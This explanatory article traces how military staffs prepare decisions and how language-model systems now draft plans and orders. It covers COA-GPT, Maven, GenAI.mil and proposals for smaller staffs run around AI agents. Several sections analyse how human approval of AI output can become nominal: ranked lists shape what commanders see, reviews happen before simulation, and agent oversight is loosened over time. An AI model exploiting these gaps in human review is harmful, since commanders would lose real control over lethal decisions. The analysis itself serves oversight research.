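# Human oversight of AI-drafted decisions in military staff work

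## How a military staff prepares a decision

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare options and write orders for a commander. The commander decides and signs, but other people do nearly all the reading, calculating and drafting beforehand. In the 2020s, staffs have begun to give some of the drafting to large language models, which are AI models trained on text that write and analyse documents on request. The person who signs remains formally responsible for the result. Some analysts want to use these models to shrink the staff, some would limit them to producing drafts for human authors, and others expect human approval to become a formality. They all make assumptions about how well approval worked when people wrote everything, and those assumptions are often too favourable.

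### Why commanders have staffs

An army brigade has several thousand soldiers, and its commander cannot personally count the fuel, study the river crossings, follow the enemy and write instructions for half a dozen battalions. A staff divides that work, but under the US Army's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1940), the commander alone answers to the next superior for everything the unit does or fails to do, and cannot shift that responsibility to the staff. Orders likewise run from commander to commander, even though one commander's staff writes them and the other's reads them. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) points out that the larger the organisation and the more widely it spread this work, the more people and time each decision took.

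Ancient armies already had staff specialists. Philip of Macedon had a supply staff, an officer in charge of the camp and an engineer for the siege weapons, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute (1974). The modern staff owes more to Louis-Alexandre Berthier, who was Napoleon's chief of staff until 1814, according to History of War's *Berthier, Louis-Alexandre (1753-1815)*. Berthier had trained under Pierre de Bourcet, who wrote a memorandum before every important decision with the situation, the course he preferred and his full reasons, according to Citizendium's *Napoleonic military staff*. Berthier excelled at turning even Napoleon's sketchiest commands into precise written orders for every unit. The biography excerpted in Isegoria's *The Emperor requests, general, that on receipt of this order you will…* adds that Napoleon rarely spotted an error in the troop numbers. He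 could hardly have checked them all, since the headquarters that he and Berthier ran had some 1,500 officers and men, according to the Fondation Napoléon.

Paul Thiébault's French staff manual of 1800 divided a headquarters into sections, each under a senior officer and all under one chief of staff, according to *Paul Thiebault's staff manual* from The Napoleonic Wars. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers built a permanent general staff of officers whom the army selected and trained for planning in peacetime and then posted to field commands. A Prussian chief of staff was expected to give the commander his opinion as well as write clear orders, and he could argue until the commander decided. The American army took its numbered staff sections from the French during the First World War. Jensen and Strohmeyer still call the resulting structure Napoleonic in *Agentic Warfare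 and the Future of Military Operations*, where they favor smaller staffs built around AI.

A staff section is a part of the staff with one function. Section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations, 4 logistics, 5 plans and 6 communications; large headquarters add numbers for matters such as finance and relations with civilians. A letter before the number shows the level of command, so the S-2 is the intelligence officer of a battalion or brigade and the G-2 is that of a division. Besides this coordinating staff, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, describes a special staff of technical experts and a personal staff who advise the commander directly. Sizes vary a good deal, and the Army text in Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014) lists workload, round-the-clock operations and the commander's preferences among the causes.

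The chief of staff, called the executive officer in a brigade, oversees the sections. This officer sets the timetable, assigns the writing and settles disputes between them. The commander is above the staff and not part of it.

### The seven steps and their products

The US Army uses the military decision-making process to turn a mission into an order. Its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the process into seven steps, which staffs normally take in sequence, going back when they learn something that undermines their earlier work.

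| Step | Main products | Who writes them | Who approves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Planning timetable, first warning order | Executive officer or chief of staff; planning team | Commander or a delegate |
| 2. Mission analysis | Analysis of enemy and terrain, mission statement, second warning order | All sections, each in its own field | Commander, at or just after a briefing |
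| 3. Course-of-action development | A sketch and a written statement of each possible plan | Planners from several sections | Commander, who may limit the options in advance |
| 4. Course-of-action analysis | War-game results, list of likely decision points | The same planners, with each section testing its own part | No separate approval; the results feed step 5 |
| 5. Course-of-action comparison | Decision matrix and recommendation | Staff | Executive officer or chief of staff, if the staff cannot agree |
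| 6. Course-of-action approval | Chosen plan, final guidance, third warning order | Commander gives the guidance; staff writes the warning order | Commander |
| 7. Orders production | Operations order with annexes | Sections write their parts; one planner compiles them | Commander, by signature |

The running estimate, a staff section's continuously updated judgement of the situation in its own field, underlies all seven steps. The Army teaches a three-column form for producing one. In the guide's example, the first column records the fact that the brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel. The second records the "so what", which is that the brigade can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The third lists the resulting actions, which are to request 400,000 more gallons from higher headquarters and to set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance if the fuel does not arrive.

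A course of action is a possible plan for carrying out the mission, prepared for comparison with others. It has to be feasible, acceptable, suitable and complete. It also has to be distinguishable from the others, so that the staff doesn't present minor variations of one plan as separate options. When time is very short, the commander may ask for only one course of action, and often supplies the idea for it.

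While planning is still under way, the staff sends subordinate units warning orders about the coming operation so that they can start their own preparations. The first warning order gives the type of operation, the general location and a provisional timetable. The second adds the approved mission and the commander's intent, and the third adds the chosen course of action. The staff then issues the operations order, which sets out what subordinate units must do. It has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) and a set of annexes, most of which the staff develops from its running estimates.

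Staffs hurry because a rule lets a headquarters use at most a third of the time between receiving a mission and executing it. The rest goes to the units below, which have their own orders to write and vehicles to load. One technique in the guide sets aside another quarter as a reserve before dividing up the remaining time. A staff therefore has little time to check its own work.

A division staff carries out these steps continuously. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, on large-scale combat, compares the daily update briefing to a new mission analysis. A planning group develops courses of action, and the division sends changes to its units in short daily orders.

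NATO's tactical planning process closely resembles the American one and also has seven steps. However, Lastovka's *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process* describes mission analysis in two parts, one on the order itself and one on factors such as terrain, weather and the adversary. NATO's process map also marks the points where a commander briefs the plan back to the superior who ordered it. China's People's Liberation Army differs more fundamentally. A political commissar shares the leadership of a unit with its commander, and the unit's Communist Party committee formally takes the major decisions, so approval is collective rather than the responsibility of one person, as in American doctrine.

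### One order, from receipt to signature

At 06:00 on Monday, a hypothetical brigade receives an order from its division to seize a river crossing and hold the far bank by 06:00 on Wednesday. The brigade may use 16 of those 48 hours to prepare its own order, which it must issue by 22:00 on Monday.

The executive officer and the operations officer first compare the division's order with the brigade's resources. They check whether the tasks contradict each other and whether the brigade has any bridging equipment. It has none, so they ask the division for some or for a different task. They cannot check the division's picture of the enemy across the river, so they list the assumptions they have inherited and send a liaison officer to ask about any that seem odd. They also issue the first warning order.

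The intelligence officer then reports that one enemy company holds the far bank. The Army calls such analysis the fundamental assumption behind the rest of the plan. The operations officer can compare the terrain with a map and ask when the drone footage was taken, which was Sunday evening. Nobody in the room can tell whether a second company arrived overnight, so the staff records "one company" as an assumption and proposes adding the question of whether the enemy has reinforced to the commander's short list of critical information. Reconnaissance leaves to find out before the plan exists. A good staff often writes down what it is taking on trust and sends someone to check.

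The logistics officer provides the fuel figure, 200,000 gallons. The planners can divide it by daily consumption to recheck how many days the fuel will last. The total is a sum of battalion reports, each based on a sergeant's reading of a gauge. The logistics officer knows which battalion tends to report late and which one rounds up, but the slide includes none of this information.

By the mission analysis briefing, the commander has already been working through the division's order on her own. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) recommends this because it gives the commander a frame of reference for assessing the staff's work quickly. She notices that the proposed mission statement includes seizing the crossing but omits holding the far bank, and she corrects it. At brigade level she also writes her own statement of intent, three to five sentences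 covering the purpose, key tasks and end state. In larger headquarters, where several planning efforts run at once, the staff may draft the statement of intent for her too.

The planners develop two courses of action. One attacks the bridge directly, and the other feints there and crosses at a ford upstream. In the war game, a member of the intelligence section plays the enemy commander and tries to defeat each plan, while the lead planner moves the brigade's units and has to show that they can cover the ground in the time the plan allows. The engineer objects that the ford will not support the heaviest vehicles. The war game is the most rigorous check in the process because each staff member who wrote part of the plan has to defend it against colleagues with different expertise. It still cannot test whether the real enemy will behave as the intelligence section expects.

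The staff then compares the plans in a table, which can mislead. The Army warns that if a staff merely ranks the plans on each criterion and adds up the ranks, the result may treat a gallon of fuel as equal to a casualty. Planners should therefore show the commander the definitions and raw figures along with the scores, and tell her about any serious disagreements between them. She can question the weights, but she has to take the casualty estimate largely on trust from the personnel section and the surgeon. In this example, she picks the ford, moves the heaviest vehicles to the bridge and wants the reserve closer to the river.

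It is now early evening, and the guide's rule of thumb leaves 15 to 20 per cent of the brigade's planning time, or about three hours, for writing the order. The sections write their annexes and a planner from the operations section combines them. In a check called reconciliation, the executive officer then reads the whole order for internal agreement and finds that the logistics annex puts the fuel point on a road that the main text reserves for tanks. Next, in the crosswalk, the staff compares the order with those of the division and the neighbouring brigades. Both checks catch disagreements between documents, but they miss an error that is the same in all of them, such as a wrong fuel total that every section has copied.

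At 21:50 the commander signs the base order. Under Army practice she normally does not sign the annexes, though she should review them before signing the order. She has written perhaps a page of what she is approving. Shortly afterwards the battalion commanders receive the order and repeat it back to her in their own words so she can check whether they have understood it.

The commander could verify almost nothing in that order directly, but she could question the officers who wrote it. She could ask the logistics officer where the 200,000 came from and learn about the battalion that rounds up, or ask the intelligence officer how sure he was and see him hesitate. An officer can explain what he left out and why, or admit that he guessed, which is useful to know at 20:00 on Monday. Commanders since Napoleon have approved work they did not write on roughly these terms.

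### How often the checks fail

Units do not always carry out this process properly. According to *7-41 Signature*, a Marine Corps University training lesson, a common problem is that the commander signs the order before the staff has found or corrected its gaps. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in 2015 that trainers had watched units lose, over the previous decade, much of their ability to carry out the process in detail. It also reported that early errors do more damage the longer planning goes on. In 2023, the U.S. Army's staff handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* was still intended to reverse negative trends from exercises.

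Inexperience is one reason for weak checking within a staff. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) describes battalions whose planners are so new that one primary planner does most of the work and focuses on movement, while the rest make only modest, unsynchronised contributions. The order looks like the work of a whole staff, but the commander can question only one author, who may know little about fuel. Army exercise observers writing in Small Wars Journal found that even at division level, course-of-action development may not get the scrutiny and time it needs. These are trainers' impressions from exercises, without counts, so they make it likely that weak checking is common but don't show how common.

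Questioning also fails when authors have a reason to mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) recounts that the US command in Vietnam measured progress by enemy dead, and that units inflated the figures to please their superiors. He cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. Each report had a human author whom somebody could have questioned, but the figures kept going up the chain of command through people who mostly did not believe in the measure.

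### Terms for approval and advice

A *human-in-the-loop* arrangement requires a person to approve a system's output before it takes effect. If software had drafted the brigade's order, the commander would have been in the loop because she signed it, no matter how carefully she had read it.

*Nominal approval* is approval by someone who has the authority to refuse but has not understood or checked the output. If she had signed at 21:50 without opening the fuel annex or asking anyone about it, her approval of that annex would have been nominal, whoever wrote it.

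*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Lastovka sees the risk as early as the first step, where a hurried planner may accept an AI-generated timetable without reviewing it.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice that is good enough to use. A logistics officer shows it by throwing out a sound fuel forecast because the same program was wrong last month.

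*Anchoring* is the tendency of a first proposal to influence all later thinking about a problem. It was a hazard of staff work long before computers, and the military decision-making process partly protects against it. The staff sets its criteria for judging courses of action during mission analysis, before it has any, and the commander forms her own view of the problem before she hears the staff's. Both protections depend on this sequence, so they do little for a staff that has a complete draft plan in front of it at 06:15.

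## How AI systems draft staff products and where they are used

To give a brigade staff a complete draft plan fifteen minutes after an order arrives, software has to collect the order and the latest reports, find the doctrine that applies, and pass all of this to a large language model to write the draft. Some systems also call separate programs to work out routes or simulate a battle. The officers who review the draft see only parts of this process, and their chance of catching an error depends on which parts they see.

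### From an order to a draft

If the logistics officer of the brigade at the river crossing asks for a draft fuel annex, the software first takes in the division's order and the brigade's own data, such as unit positions and fuel reports. These data include the fuel total of 200,000 gallons. The logistics officer knows that one battalion rounds up its fuel figures, but the software doesn't receive that information unless somebody types it in.

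The next stage is retrieval. A language model's training does not include this morning's order, and a headquarters' whole library is usually too large to give to the model. The software therefore searches the library for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives. The quality of the library matters a lot. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated collection of approved procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) moved its policy-search tool, GAMECHANGER, into the portal where personnel already use language models.

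The model then generates the annex a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. This method suits summaries and standard formats. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well and could rewrite the summaries at other lengths. But when they asked it again on another day which military documents it could usefully summarise, it gave a different list for no apparent reason. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Newer models are far more capable, but two officers who send the same request can still get different drafts.

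Calculation is a separate problem. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only so much computing for each piece of text and will invent answers when a task needs more. Sikka's limit applies to a model working alone. An AI agent is software that uses a large language model and other programs to carry out several steps towards a goal. It can send the fuel figures and the route to a planning program and copy the answer into the annex, though the answer's accuracy then depends on the figures it sent.

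Finally, the officer comments on the draft, and the model generates a new version. The table shows what the officer can see and correct during this process.

| Stage | What the officer sees | What the officer can change | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The list of orders and reports | Add, remove or correct a report | A report that never arrived |
| Retrieval | The passages used, if the software shows them | Ask for another document | A relevant passage that the search did not find |
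| Generation | A finished draft | Edit or reject any part | A fluent sentence with no source behind it |
| Calculation | A route, a score or a ranking | The assumptions, if the software shows them | Something the program leaves out, such as mud |
| Revision | A new version | Comment again | A change in a paragraph that nobody mentioned |

### COA-GPT as an algorithm

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes work at the US Army's research laboratory that used a language model for most of this chain. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is obsolete, but the paper includes the prompts, so readers can follow the method in detail.

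Their test was also a river crossing. Sixteen friendly units had to cross from west to east over some of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The battle took place in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with the game's siege tanks standing in for Abrams tanks. COA-GPT worked as follows:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains the mission, the coordinates of the bridges, a record of every unit's type and position, a few sentences of doctrine and two permitted commands. One command sends a unit to a point, fighting whatever it meets, and the other sends it against a particular enemy unit.
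2. The model returns a course of action in JSON, a text format that other programs can process. The output has a name, an overview of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit.
3. The software turns the output into a map with arrows and a short summary, which is what the human reviewer sees.
4. The reviewer types a comment, and the model generates a revised plan. This repeats until the reviewer approves it.
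5. The software translates the commands into game instructions, plays the battle several times and reports the score and the losses.

The score can be written as

R = 10 × (C + E − B − F),

where C counts units advancing over a bridge, E enemy units destroyed, B retreats back over a bridge and F friendly units lost. A plan that gets 12 units across, destroys ten enemy units and loses eight scores 140. So does a plan that gets 12 across, destroys five and loses three. Most commanders would care which of the two they were approving. The Army's warning about adding up ranks in a decision table applies here too.

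For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. Without human comments, the text-only version outscored the earlier AI planners on average. Comments raised the scores further and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because each unit received one command at the start and followed it to the end, while the human expert and the other planners could change their orders throughout. The enemy was easy to fight because it followed a script, with most of its units waiting at the crossings.

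Goecks and Waytowich used the same two human comments every time. The first sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout to one bridge and split everything else into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Together, the comments gave all 16 friendly units a task. The improved score with comments therefore partly measures a plan that a person had written in two sentences. It shows that the model could turn those sentences into working orders, but not that a tired commander would have thought of them.

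In the military decision-making process, the staff war-games a plan before the commander approves it. COA-GPT instead ran its simulation after the reviewer approved the plan, so the reviewer judged a map and a summary without knowing the expected losses. The software doesn't require this order, and a headquarters could easily reverse it.

A map can also hide errors in the underlying commands. In the sample plan in COA-GPT's prompt, the command for an aviation unit contains an infantry unit's identification number. To catch a similar error in a finished plan, a reviewer would have to notice that an arrow on the map started in the wrong place.

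### Planners that search for the best score

The earlier AI planners in this comparison used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the same battle repeatedly and shifts towards the choices that earn more points. The best of them started from one human demonstration and needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. It could react during the fight, but would have needed more training to handle a new map or a different mix of forces. COA-GPT could handle such a change with only a new description and a few seconds.

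The two methods give a reviewer different things to check. An optimiser has an explicit objective, so an officer can judge whether its scoring rewards the right behaviour, but it gives no reasons for a particular move. A language model gives reasons in the staff's own vocabulary. COA-GPT's prompt required every overview to explain why the plan met most of the Army's standard criteria, including feasibility. The model would therefore argue that a plan was feasible whether or not it was, without calculating the fuel or time the plan needed.

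Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose combining the approaches in a decision-support system, which is software that gives information, options or recommendations to a person who decides. They work in South Korea, two of them for its defence ministry and defence research agency. In their design, a language model extracts the tasks and purpose from the higher headquarters' order. Other programs build a terrain map from layers such as roads, rivers and high ground, and add the weather.

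The system then combines the enemy's doctrine with sightings to estimate where unseen enemy units are. On the resulting map, solid lines mark units somebody has observed and dashed lines mark units the software has inferred. Marking them differently is a good idea because it preserves a distinction that the brigade's staff had to make by writing "one company" on a list of assumptions.

The system uses this map to generate several courses of action and war-games each one against the enemy's most likely plan. It compares them by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, then recommends one. Park and colleagues want the commander to see how the software reached each prediction and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. They think mission analysis needs the most precision of any step, because a misread order undermines every later step.

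The paper is a blueprint and reports no trial of the whole system. The same enemy map feeds both the programs that generate the plans and the simulation that scores them, a problem that better explanations would not fix. If the software has put a dashed company on the wrong hill, the programs will plan every option around that hill, and the plans will succeed in the simulation. An intelligence officer who looked at the map before planning began would be more likely to catch the mistake than a commander comparing success rates at the end.

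### Office drafting

Most known military use of language models is in offices. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), while a contract dispute kept out Anthropic's Claude. The portal is for unclassified work, including sensitive material that the Pentagon does not publish.

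By July 2026, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September, a senior official gave the same number of users, out of about 3 million personnel, and said that roughly half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Another official gave a higher figure that week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), so the 1.7 million was probably out of date.

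These totals include a lot of light use. CDAO counted tens of millions of prompts from 1.6 million people in the first six months, or about 12 to 60 prompts each on average. The number of agents is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a custom agent may be little more than saved instructions and reference files for a recurring task, such as filling in travel forms.

The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) says that ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested that logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or to draft transport requirements. Officials from OpenAI and the department told Nextgov that they did not want the portal's models used for combat.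 That separation is hard to maintain in staff work, because a logistics officer may put supply reports reconciled with ChatGPT Mil into a running estimate, which the staff may then use to decide how far a brigade can advance.

The clearest published example of a finished product is a report to Congress. Writing such a report is typical work for an action officer, a staff officer who carries one assignment from request to finished paper, mainly in a large headquarters. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon research official, told a short-handed team to write the report with GenAI.mil. About a week later, the team called it the best report it had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and the only assessment of its quality came from the team itself.

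Some units build their own tools with help from technical specialists sent by a Pentagon task force. MeriTalk describes one team of specialists that built an agent with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell. The same team made an agent that drafts spot reports, or brief accounts of an event, for the officials guarding the 2026 World Cup. The people who use these agents can at least say what a good report looks like. The Pentagon also plans to put commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, where staffs do much of their operational planning.

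### Operational planning

Public evidence is thinner on software that drafts plans for real operations. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write on behalf of Scale AI about Thunderforge, a military planning project the company works on. They focus on large contingency plans, which they say take two years to write, fill binders and are often obsolete by the time they are delivered. Thunderforge's agents are meant to run thousands of simulations overnight, test a plan's assumptions and keep it current as conditions change. Unlike COA-GPT, Thunderforge would give the commander the simulation results before the decision. But Tadross and Jonker write largely about what the agents will do, and Scale AI has a commercial interest in the project.

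Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is closer to current operations. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project, and the software companies Palantir and Lumbra supply technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* says the network will recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting, with humans in supervisory roles.

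The department stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. A commander who picks from a list does keep that decision, but the agents' output determines which developments get an option, and the commander is unlikely to ask about one that never reached the screen. Ranking has a similar effect when the list is too long to read in full. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes an Air Force experiment in which two systems produced more than 6,000 ranked solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

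Headquarters are still working out how much of AI agents' work to check. Army Cyber Command decides task by task whether an agent may act alone, as its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, explained in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). In October 2026 a human still had to approve all of the agents' work, though Eubank expected to loosen this requirement as they improved. A single command with a few dozen agents can probably manage such a review, but it looks much harder across the department. A defence intelligence security official told Washington Technology that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

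### Targeting support and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is Palantir, is the most widely used of the operational tools. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Harper reported in September 2026 that the system had more than 100,000 users. All US combatant commands use it, and it has replaced six to ten older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

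Maven brings satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces onto one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and the user confirms or corrects the label. The user can then compare available nearby aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result. The user therefore has two obvious chances to intervene, when checking the label and when choosing the weapon.

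In Maven, language models answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. These functions extend the software's use beyond targeting to the ordinary work of the intelligence and operations sections. Anthropic's Claude supplied them at the time of CSIS's account, and according to press reports, the US military used Claude through Maven in the war against Iran.

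In the first 24 hours of that war, in 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. Many teams worked at once and some targets may have been on file for years, so the average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each. The total is good evidence that the system works at scale, but it gives little indication of how closely people checked each proposal. CSIS also doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of image recognition or ordinary databases.

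The war also exposed a gap in planning. The Pentagon's AI chief told a conference that the department needed a better way to plan operations around a 90-day outlook for its munitions. Maven had made it much easier to find and strike targets, but logistics staff still have to work out what munitions will be left in the third month. The Pentagon is now extending Maven to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets.

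Training is catching up with this spread. In early 2026 the Army began preparing an eight-hour practical course for operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army). Eight hours is enough to learn the interface, but learning when to distrust what it shows probably takes longer.

### Allied and Chinese systems

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. That September, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on decision-making and targeting, worth up to £750 million over five years. Allied officers may therefore come to plan from the same kind of display as their American colleagues. This should make it easier to share a picture of the battle, but an error in the common software could also reach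 several national staffs at once.

Johansson and Riihonen report that a NATO research group on military uses of language models is looking at how to adapt commercial models, which may invent facts or carry political biases that a headquarters would not want. An earlier NATO team stressed that the models needed an accurate grasp of military terms. If a model writes "seize" in an order when the commander meant "secure", the battalion receives a different task.

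China's People's Liberation Army has an additional motive. Its own newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Chinese military writers have reportedly looked to decision-support systems to compensate for these weaknesses. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's openly available Llama model into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. ChatBIT was a research project, and there is little public evidence of what Chinese staffs use in the field. If decision-support software does reach those staffs, the officers who need it most will also be the least able to tell when its plan is wrong.

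## The case for smaller staffs built around AI agents

Most systems now in use add AI to a staff without changing its sections or size. Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer think this wastes much of the benefit. In a July 2025 report for CSIS, they propose replacing the large headquarters with a small team of officers who direct AI agents. Jensen runs the CSIS Futures Lab and is a US Army reserve officer. Strohmeyer, a retired Air Force officer, leads work on military agents at Scale AI, which sells them to the Pentagon. They disclose that the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, supported the research.

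### Why headquarters grew, and why that is a problem

Jensen's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, in Defense One, describes how headquarters added people for air, space and information warfare as armed forces took on each one. The additions brought diminishing returns and made coordination much harder. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that a new specialty such as cyber brings real expertise, but its officers have to reconcile their work with that of every other section. Going from six sections to nine raises the number of pairs that might disagree from 15 to 36. The coordination burden is smaller than these counts suggest, since many pairs have little to discuss and a chief of staff settles disputes, but it still grows faster than the staff.

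The complaint has some independent support. Van Riper's qualitative study of US combatant commands, *Organizational Ambidexterity through Intellectual Capital Configurations*, found that a "highly mechanistic" structure made it harder for the commands to exploit what they knew while exploring new ideas. But a rigid headquarters could perhaps become more flexible without cutting staff.

Large headquarters are also easy to find and strike. In an image of the electronic emissions from a brigade training in California, the command posts show up bright red. Jensen points to Russia's "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine as a warning of what precision artillery, missiles and drones can do to a headquarters that stays in one place. Jensen and Strohmeyer read Chinese doctrine as aiming to paralyse American decision-making with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks, so a headquarters that cannot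 disperse might not survive the first attacks.

AI agents are supposed to let a headquarters handle more information without adding people. They would combine intelligence reports and update running estimates, and officers would spend the time saved on "what if" questions. A smaller staff needs less equipment, gives off weaker signals and can move more easily. A brigade could plan faster by giving agents to the staff it already has, but it would become harder to find only if it removed people and equipment from its headquarters.

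### Three designs for a staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer base their designs on the work of three sociologists, Bruno Latour, Harrison White and Andrew Abbott.

The *networked staff*, which draws on Latour, keeps the familiar staff functions but shrinks each section and gives it an agent. A few intelligence officers use their agent to predict what the enemy might do. The prediction goes straight to the agent for fires (artillery, missiles and air strikes), which proposes areas to target and checks them against munitions stocks. Officers review their own agent's conclusions before the commander receives them. In the brigade at the river crossing, the logistics officer would still be there to mention the battalion that rounds up its fuel. Jensen and Strohmeyer found that this review could slow the flow of data, and that the design could fail if an enemy broke the links between agents. They also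 worry that sections could form conflicting pictures of the battle with nobody clearly in charge of resolving them.

White's ideas led to the *relational staff*, which has the fewest people. Its agents work in clusters called netdoms, each covering all the usual staff functions and producing complete plans within seconds. One netdom might plan to defend an area while another plans an attack to disrupt the enemy's preparations. A human "switcher", probably the commander, chooses between the plans. This design relies most heavily on one person's judgement, but that person sees only finished plans and has no logistics officer on hand to explain a plan's fuel figure. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect it to fail if the commander lacks the experience to ask the right questions. Switchers would also be scarce and hard to replace, and China might try to blackmail or assassinate them before a war began.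 But they think a human switcher could prevent escalation in the confusing first days of a blockade, as Soviet submarine commanders did through restraint in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

They prefer the *adaptive staff*, which is based on Abbott's work. A small staff asks a planning agent for a plan, such as a defence along a ridge and a river, and adds lessons from past battles. Operations agents test the draft against supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely routes, then send back corrections. The commander steers the staff and chooses from options that the agents keep updating. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025) makes a similar case on theoretical grounds, arguing that officers and agents should revise plans together throughout an operation because fixed plans oversimplify a battle that keeps changing.

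Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that an adaptive staff could lose time waiting for the next update, so they want explicit thresholds for when it has enough feedback to act. Constant revision can also delay subordinate units. This design intends that no decision is ever final, so a battalion that has already moved its vehicles to a ford may receive a slightly better plan to cross at a bridge. The battalion may need hours to turn around, even though the agents can revise the plan in seconds.

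### How AI models graded the designs

The three test scenarios came from Chinese doctrine, with Taiwan as the usual target. In a joint blockade, China cuts the island's sea and air links. A joint firepower strike hits command centres, logistics hubs and air defences. A joint landing campaign puts troops ashore to seize ground for a larger force.

The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, staff history and military doctrine into Donovan, a Scale AI product. They then gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same series of prompts. Each model had to show that it understood a theorist, imagine a staff based on the theory, list that staff's strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would perform in each campaign. In winter 2024, three workshops of about ten experienced officers each discussed the answers. The AI models produced the scores, 90 for each design.

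| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Joint firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Joint landing campaign | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

The relational staff won the landing scenario, but according to the report's summary, the adaptive staff scored highest across all scenarios. Jensen repeated this claim in Defense One. Jensen and Strohmeyer also give the adaptive staff an overall mean of 4.39, but its three scores in the table average 4.23. It leads overall with either figure.

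A bigger problem is that nobody scored an existing staff, although Jensen and Strohmeyer list as a key finding that smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options, faster, than larger legacy organisations. Nobody timed a staff producing a plan, either. The AI models graded descriptions of staffs that they had helped to write, and they often assumed that the communications network would survive. The differences between the designs were statistically significant, but this shows only that the models fairly consistently rated one description higher, not that a headquarters built that way would win.

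Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". They mainly recommend a multiyear series of war games to test different staff designs against the same threats. The exercise was a reasonable way to produce designs worth testing, but it provides almost no evidence for cutting a real staff.

### Cutting producers and keeping challengers

Richards and Arrington make a narrower proposal to cut most heavily among the people who produce information and least among those with the expertise to challenge it. They would largely preserve the part of the headquarters that coordinates the work and is accountable for it.

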